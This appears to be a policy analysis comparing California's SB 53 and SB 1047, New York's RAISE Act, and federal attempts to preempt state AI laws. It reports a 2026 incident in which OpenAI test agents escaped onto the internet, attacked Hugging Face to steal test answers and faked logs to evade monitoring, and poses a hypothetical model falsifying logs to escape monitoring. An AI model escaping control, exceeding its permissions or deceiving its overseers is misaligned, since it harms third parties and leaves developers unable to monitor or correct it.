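| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At least 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Developers covered | Any doing business in California | Any, but most duties need revenue above $500 million |
| Harm caused by a model | Attorney general could sue the developer | No new liability |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
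| Outside audits | Required every year | Not required |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |

### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported in October 2025 that only a few models had crossed the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

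Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including protecting unreleased models from theft, using outside assessors and managing the risks of models used only inside the company.

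California sets no safety standard that a large developer's framework must meet, but it can fine the developer for breaking that framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because promising more exposes them to more legal risk.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments of models used internally.

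All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

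The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes this narrow coverage.

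Smaller frontier developers also have to publish and report, but SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. Only the attorney general can seek the fines.

CalCompute remains a plan. Once the state provides money for it, a 14-member group must design the cluster.

SB 53 also lets developers meet the state's incident-reporting requirements by following federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard satisfies California's incident-reporting section, but breaks California law if it fails to meet that standard. This is less than OpenAI had asked for. A developer with a federal safety agreement must still publish a framework, and the European code does not count toward compliance.

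### A release and an incident

Suppose a developer above both thresholds releases a model on 2 March. On 10 April, the developer discovers that the model falsified its activity logs to escape monitoring during ordinary work inside the company, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

| When | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Before 2 March | Have a published framework in place and follow it |
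| By 2 March | Publish the transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule given to the state | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| By 11 April, only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of the discovery |
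| By 25 April | Report to the Office of Emergency Services the date of the incident, why it qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use |
| Within 30 days of any material change to its framework | Publish the new framework and the reason for the change |

The developer does not have to withdraw the model, bring in outside investigators or tell the public. The incident report is exempt from California's public records law, although the state may pass it to legislators or the federal government. Missing the 25 April deadline could cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as large.

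### Removing the target or conceding the point

One reading is that Wiener left opponents no basis for arguing that SB 53 would help China by slowing American developers. The law adds no waiting period because the transparency report is due on the day of release, and a developer can include it in the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. The legislature noted in the bill that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Writing the documents takes staff time, but the law by itself should delay a release by days at most.

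OpenAI's August letter does not fit that reading easily. Wiener had already left out liability and the shutdown duty when OpenAI warned that state rules would benefit Chinese companies. OpenAI objected to a patchwork of state laws, and narrowing the bill could not resolve that objection because even a mild state law adds another set of rules. The bill's thresholds also gave some support to the premise that China would bear a lighter burden. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the latest models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, fell below the training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

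The texts of the two bills better support the other reading, that Wiener conceded most of what the objectors wanted. He gave up liability, the shutdown duty and audits, and late amendments cut the maximum fine by 90%. Newsom's decisions also support this reading. In 2024 he objected to choosing models by their size, yet he signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold as SB 1047. The duties had changed far more than the method of choosing models. The expert report may also have swayed him, since it gave him the evidence he had asked for.

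But these concessions answered complaints about cost and legal risk, which companies would have raised even if China had no AI industry. The concessions are therefore little evidence of how persuasive the race objection was in Sacramento. Those who pressed that objection, two members of Congress and OpenAI, could not vote on either bill. This makes California a weaker test of the argument than the moratorium, which Cruz defended with that argument to the senators who were about to vote.

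### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the public can see only part of what developers have done under it. Their incident reports and internal risk summaries are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized totals until 1 January 2027. The yearly reports the law requires do not have to estimate the cost of compliance, so they will not settle whether SB 53 slows developers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes "striking advances" in AI in the year after the law passed. Those advances are evidence against a large slowdown but do not rule out a small one.

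In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

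Nobody had died or been hurt, which ruled out most of the law's categories. The fourth category, deception of the developer, is less clear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but published this only after Snow had spoken. A test of hacking skill may not count as a test designed to provoke deception, so the answer may depend on whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first. Singer and Phillips-Robins had warned in 2025 that the bar for reporting was much higher than in earlier drafts, so governments might learn too little.

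The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them and let outside investigators in. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, says the earlier bill's audits could have helped prevent such incidents. Both men had campaigned for stricter rules. It is unclear whether a yearly audit would have caught the weak monitoring in time. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight House Democrats, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

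Doubts about compliance go beyond the attack. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If so, OpenAI may have broken its own framework, a violation punishable under SB 53.

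California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The unfair competition law carries a fine of only $2,500 per violation. But Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

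The attack also changed what some former opponents of SB 1047 wanted. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety proposals and speed up two new laws on evaluators and auditors. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

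The resulting recommendations go further than SB 1047 in some respects. The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In an emergency, it could order a company to shut a model down immediately. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, which, unlike SB 53, would directly restrain the pace of development. A California bill normally takes effect the January after it passes, and faster action usually needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide on any such bill.

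## New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then rewrote it based on California's law. Her changes largely resolved the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since the biggest developers now face similar rules in both states. But the rewritten law also no longer covers some Chinese developers, which makes the race objection's second premise more accurate than before, since it holds that Chinese developers would not bear an equal burden.

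### The bill as the legislature passed it

The sponsors were two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. The sponsors dropped both provisions as concessions before the final votes.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 57 The RAISE Act*, both chambers had passed the bill by 12 June, while the US Senate was still considering the moratorium. On the day the state Senate passed the bill, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared AI without safety rules to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

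The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also banned them from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from serious crimes committed by an AI with no meaningful human intervention. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing or legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house.

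### Six months of bargaining

A New York governor has ten days to act on a bill, or 30 when the legislature is out of session, but that period begins only when legislators deliver the bill. Because the Senate had passed the RAISE Act first, its sponsor could ask to delay delivery, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. This gave Hochul time to negotiate changes in exchange for her signature. Andrews reports that the sponsors also had a deadline, because the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year.

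Hochul's opening offer copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, the legislators refused to weaken their bill that much, and the talks stalled. The eventual deal kept SB 53's text as its base but restored several of the legislators' own provisions.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden thought the Justice Department would probably challenge the law in court. In her approval memo, Hochul complained of broad compliance obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*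 (2026). That criticism applies best to the ban on unsafe models, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk.

Hochul signed the legislature's stricter version of the bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that she did so on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes the next year. They introduced the changes on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after its signing, so on paper the stricter rules applied for eight days before the amendments repealed them. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

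### What changed

The amended text appears in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train, or copied from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Any frontier developer, but most duties need revenue above $500 million |
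| Releasing an unsafe model | Banned | Not banned |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The amendments cut the fines by 90%, as California's legislators had done with theirs. The June bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to stop breaking the law, which might have meant withdrawing a model. That power may have mattered more than the fines to companies of this size, but the amended law's penalty clause provides only for fines.

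The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, but it no longer covers many of the incidents in the June bill. That bill covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of safety controls. Such an event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The amended law uses California's four categories, three of which require actual harm.

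The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates the difference. Under the June bill, OpenAI would have found it hard to deny that this was either autonomous behaviour or a failure of controls, though it could have disputed the increase in risk. Under the amended law, the attack would raise the same doubt as it did in California.

Some of the changes broadened the law. It now covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the June bill, and adds cyberattacks and models that evade human control.

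### What New York adds to California's law

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting as soon as they have reason to believe one has occurred. California gives them 15 days. A company that discovered on 10 April that a model had deceived it in a reportable way would have until 13 April to tell New York and until 25 April to tell California.

Repeat violations can cost three times as much in New York. Developers there must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. City & State reports that legislators added the words "in detail" and replaced "approach" with "handle". A company can say how it approaches a risk without committing to much, so the new wording should make vague frameworks easier to challenge.

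The oversight office is probably the most important addition, because the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make and enforce rules. New York can therefore fill in some details of the law without passing another one. Starting in 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with anonymized incident totals and any changes it recommends to the law.

New York's law is weaker than California's in one respect, because it has no equivalent whistleblower protections. Its sponsors had given those up before the June vote.

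California does not make developers register, and New York does. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the statement must contain:

- every name under which the company does business, and the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices;
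- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years;
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns at least 50%;
- three people whom officials can contact.

Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes ownership. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

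Registration will not delay a model for long, because the office collects facts about the company and does not judge whether its models are safe. A company that fails to file owes a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue at which a company must register.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

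### The race objection in New York

Leading the Future, a super PAC campaigning against Bores's run for Congress, argued most directly that regulation would help China. Andrews reports that it described the June bill as part of a patchwork of state laws that would hold back American developers and "open the door for China".

Most of the bill's requirements concerned documents, tests and reports. Like SB 53's, they would not necessarily have delayed a release for long, but the ban on unsafe models could have stopped one altogether. In principle, the ban would have applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and few people would argue that America needs to release those quickly to stay ahead of China. But the bill did not define "unreasonable risk", and a first violation could have brought a fine of up to $10 million, so a cautious company might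 also have held back safe models. This is the strongest argument for the super PAC's claim, but Hochul's deal removed the ban.

The super PAC had no formal power over the bill. Trump had some power over the outcome through his order, which he justified partly by the race with America's adversaries, but Hochul signed the bill anyway. She had already won large concessions by then, but neither explanation given for them depends on China. Hochul said she wanted them because the bill was vague, and Andrews attributes them to pressure from the technology industry.

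Hochul did answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, saying the law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, preferred a single federal standard but called the combination "a big step in the right direction". Four months earlier, OpenAI had warned California that state rules would benefit China. The change in tone suggests that OpenAI had worried more about differences between state laws than about the duties in a law like SB 53.

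The sponsors never directly answered the claim about China. When Hochul signed the bill, Gounardes said that innovation and safety "don't have to be at odds" and that New York could lead in both. He disputed the premise that rules slow developers but offered no evidence.

### How the revenue threshold helped Chinese developers

The June bill was meant to cover Chinese companies too. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, a news report on its passage, lists DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside OpenAI and Google among the companies the bill would regulate. City & State reports that developers in countries such as China generally have lower revenue, but that a standard based on compute spending would have covered them. California's text used a revenue threshold instead.

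The June bill might not have covered even DeepSeek, the obvious example. In autumn 2025 its latest models had been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the bill could have covered it only through the clause on knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* notes that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using this technique on ChatGPT. The clause covered a distilled model that cost more than $5 million to train if the larger model was itself a frontier model under the bill, and few models were large enough to qualify at the time.

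Even then, DeepSeek would have needed to spend more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. If each distilled model cost $6 million, it would have had to train 17 of them. The bill counted only the final training run of each model, not failed experiments or salaries. It also priced computing at average American cloud rates, so cheap electricity in China would not have kept a company under the limit.

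The revenue threshold does not exempt every Chinese developer. The law adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, and Alibaba's online shopping business alone takes in far more than $500 million a year. If Alibaba trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and offers it in New York, it will have the same duties as OpenAI. It is less clear whether DeepSeek exceeds the threshold, because it does not publish its revenue and the law might also count the revenue of the hedge fund its founder runs.

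The companies that gained most are independent developers with large investments and few sales. The table shows how both versions would apply to four hypothetical Chinese developers that offer their models in New York.

| Developer | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $200 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | All duties | Basic publication and incident reports, with no fines for failing to provide them |
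| Start-up that spent $120 million on a series of distilled models, each above $5 million but below 10²⁶ FLOP | All duties | None |
| Start-up with $200 million in revenue that spent $60 million training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Basic publication and incident reports, with no fines for failing to provide them |
| Part of a group with $50 billion in revenue that spent $150 million training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | All duties | All duties |

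American start-ups with little revenue benefit in the same way, so the change did not specifically favour China. But OpenAI and Google, with revenue far above $500 million, remain fully covered, while some Chinese start-ups competing with them are not. The June bill would have treated these companies more equally on paper, though New York would still have struggled to collect fines from those with no American assets.

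### Stronger than California's law, weaker than the June bill

Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". Bores said the negotiations had moved the bill beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was not the ceiling. Their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the new office among the improvements. It also says that technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. The comparison with California supports the sponsors, except that New York's law lacks whistleblower protections.

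Some AI safety advocates compared the law with the June bill instead, and complained that the amendments had considerably weakened it. They have the stronger argument about what Hochul removed, because she took out the only rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, along with the attorney general's power to seek a court order. Under the amended law, the state will learn more about what developers are doing but have little power to stop them.

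Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the laws in both states but called them "the starting point, not the finish line". In September 2026 Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time employee and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Even the June bill had not required a kill switch.

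## Attempts to override state AI laws after the Senate vote

Supporters of preemption lost the Senate vote 99–1 and tried again later the same month. By December 2026 they had tried federal grants, the yearly defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits and a bipartisan draft bill, but none of these had overridden a state law. A Utah bill failed after the White House criticised it. Colorado weakened its AI law soon after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it, although the state's politicians had been trying to rewrite the law since 2024. The freeze on state laws proposed in 2025 came with no federal rules, but by June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House were offering federal safety duties in exchange for preemption.

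### The AI Action Plan and the defence bill

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. The plan also said the government should not interfere with prudent state laws. It named no state law and set no deadline, so a governor could not have told from it whether signing a particular bill would reduce the state's federal funding. Newsom signed SB 53 two months later.

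In November, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the NDAA. Trump backed the idea on 18 November, writing on his social network that without a single federal standard, China would easily catch up in the AI race. The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, so sponsors could have written a plain ban on state AI laws without tying it to broadband money. But with 53 Republicans in the Senate, they needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, and one more for every Republican who still objected.

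In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the preemption measure, and Congress passed the bill without it. Members never voted on it separately, so the episode shows little about how many of them accepted the argument that regulation helps China.

The White House had already drafted an executive order as an alternative. The draft, which leaked the day after Trump's post, included an instruction to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on 11 December. It followed failed attempts to attach a moratorium to must-pass bills, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues,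 2025).

### How the December order works

Since Trump could not cancel state laws himself, the order tells agencies to put pressure on states with powers they already have.

The order required the Attorney General to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. According to its text in the Federal Register, the order suggests challenging laws on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. Helping China is not among the suggested grounds. The objection that a state law helps China can explain why the government sues, but the government cannot win on that objection because a law can harm American industry and still be constitutional.

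The Commerce Department had to publish a list of onerous state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. The second category could cover frontier AI laws like California's and New York's, if officials accepted the argument that requiring companies to publish a safety framework is unconstitutional compelled speech.

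Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, lobbied the department over the list. In a letter released by Evans's office, they warned that the United States risked ceding AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party. They named the RAISE Act as a target and called New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global.

States on the list were to lose access to non-deployment funds, the money left in the $42.45 billion broadband programme after states have paid for new connections. The order also directs agencies to consider attaching conditions to other discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could then qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. The approach resembles Cruz's final version of the moratorium, but Congress has not approved it. The order therefore withholds broadband money only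 "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The remaining instructions concern federal standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting rule for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

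That bill was not supposed to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill and do not stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law.

| Instruction | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Create the litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | The Justice Department created it in January |
| List onerous state laws | 11 March | Commerce had not published a list by late April |
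| Set conditions for leftover broadband money | 11 March | Commerce missed the deadline |
| Explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws | 11 March | The FTC proposed a statement in July |
| Consider a national reporting rule | Within 90 days of the Commerce list | The FCC's deadline depends on the list |
| Recommend a federal law | No date | The White House published four pages in March |

The order puts several of these steps in sequence, as the law firm Baker Botts points out, so the missing list delayed more than one of them. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) attributes the delays partly to the difficulty of quickly writing new policies that would survive in court.

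The FTC's statement shows how hard it was to override state AI laws. The FTC argued that federal law bans deception and users expect accurate answers, so a state law that forces a company to distort its answers conflicts with federal law and is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had repealed about seven weeks before the statement.

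Another weakness of the theory is that a company might be able to obey both governments by telling users what it had changed and why, because the FTC would pursue companies that distort outputs towards undisclosed objectives (Arnold & Porter, 2026). In comments published by EFF (2026), civil liberties groups made the more basic objection that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. A policy statement also lacks the force of a federal regulation, so a judge would still have to decide whether the conflict exists.

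### Broadband money without a clear AI condition

About $20 billion in broadband money was still on hold in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). The delay put some pressure on every state waiting for money, including those with no AI laws to repeal. In September, the Commerce Department let states use part of the money for a new round of projects and promised to explain other permitted uses later (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). States were still waiting for that explanation at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

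California accepted a $1.4 billion grant in November, although advocacy groups had urged it to refuse for fear that the terms would preempt state regulations. The state's utilities commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Neenan (2026) writes in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration gave the letter little weight. The two sides may end up in court over what California agreed to. Their dispute is about state laws in general, so it is weak evidence of whether the threat in Trump's order has worked against AI laws.

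### Utah's bill and Colorado's rewrite

The White House can press state legislators to drop a bill, which requires no legal authority. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's legislators that it was categorically opposed to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had not passed when the session ended in March.

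Many state bills fail without federal pressure, so this sequence of events does not prove that the White House killed the Utah bill. But such pressure should work best in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature and have reasons to avoid a fight with Trump. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and called the approach "whack-a-mole". Hochul and Newsom, both Democrats, had much less to lose by ignoring White House pressure.

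Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to prevent discrimination by algorithms used in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. It was the only state law that Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

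Officials used the race with other countries to explain the intervention. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, said that success in the AI race depended on removing barriers to innovation, and that laws like Colorado's threatened national and economic security. In court, the Justice Department (2026) instead argued that Colorado's act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the complaint did not mention burdens on other states. The equal protection claim would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate discrimination.

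On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI law. The state's attorney general had agreed to the suspension because legislators were already rewriting the law, according to LexBlog. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May.

The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies no longer have to assess the risk of discrimination in advance. From January 2027, they must tell applicants for jobs, college places and loans when AI will help judge them. A rejected applicant can ask what data the company used and request "meaningful human review".

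Most of the evidence points to a dispute within Colorado as the cause of the rewrite, though supporters of Trump's order could count it as a success. Polis had invited changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, four months before the order. Polis had also supported the federal moratorium, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Late in 2025 he convened technology companies, business groups, progressive organizations and unions to negotiate the new text. Their work was well under way when the Justice Department intervened, and legislators made few changes to the result. Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, called it a bill "nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with" (Klamann, *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*).

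Federal pressure may still have given the companies more bargaining power, because without an agreement the old act would have faced two opponents in court. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much difference that made.

LawFuel reports that Klamann thought the rewrite made the lawsuit moot, but that the case remained technically open and the suspension also covers the new law. xAI has 28 days after Colorado finishes its detailed rules to ask for an injunction, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court decides. For example, if the state finished on 15 January 2027, xAI filed by the 12 February deadline and the court decided on 1 April, Colorado could not enforce the law until 15 April, three and a half months after it takes effect.

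### The ruling in Minnesota

Opponents of state AI laws suffered their clearest court defeat in Minnesota. In May 2026, its legislators voted 197–1 across both chambers to ban websites and apps from letting people use AI to create nude images of others, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued five days before the law took effect in August, arguing that it violated the right to free speech.

The Justice Department filed a statement in the case on 18 August. It did not take a side on whether the judge should block the law, but it warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), which is the first premise of the race objection.

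On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. A court deciding such a request must consider the public interest as well as the legal merits, so the warning about the industry had an unusually good chance of affecting the decision. The judge found that the balance "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI had not disputed the harm from such images and had waited nearly three months to sue. A court might weigh a frontier safety law differently, because the harm it aims to prevent has mostly not happened yet.

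### The Great American AI Act

The White House sent Congress its recommendations, a four-page list of priorities, in March 2026. Axios reported that Republicans would struggle to fit them all into one bill that could win Democratic votes.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had promoted the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much fuller proposal on 4 June. Two more members from each party joined them. The 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules. Obernolte had said in 2025 that Congress could not preempt something with nothing.

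Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering much the same topics as California's, including catastrophic risk, theft of model weights and models escaping oversight inside the company. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

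Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, creating national standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. State attorneys general could enforce those standards. The draft would thus add audit and whistleblower duties that New York's law lacks. But its text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The office also acknowledged that the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content.

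The states would lose more by giving up the power to pass stronger laws. California's latest recommendations include minimum safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and limits on using AI to design its successors. The standards and the limits, at least, would regulate development, so the draft would probably block them for three years. Colorado's new law should survive because it concerns the use of AI in decisions. Minnesota's law is harder to classify. It regulates what apps let people do, but a company might have to change its model to comply, and could argue that the law therefore regulates development.

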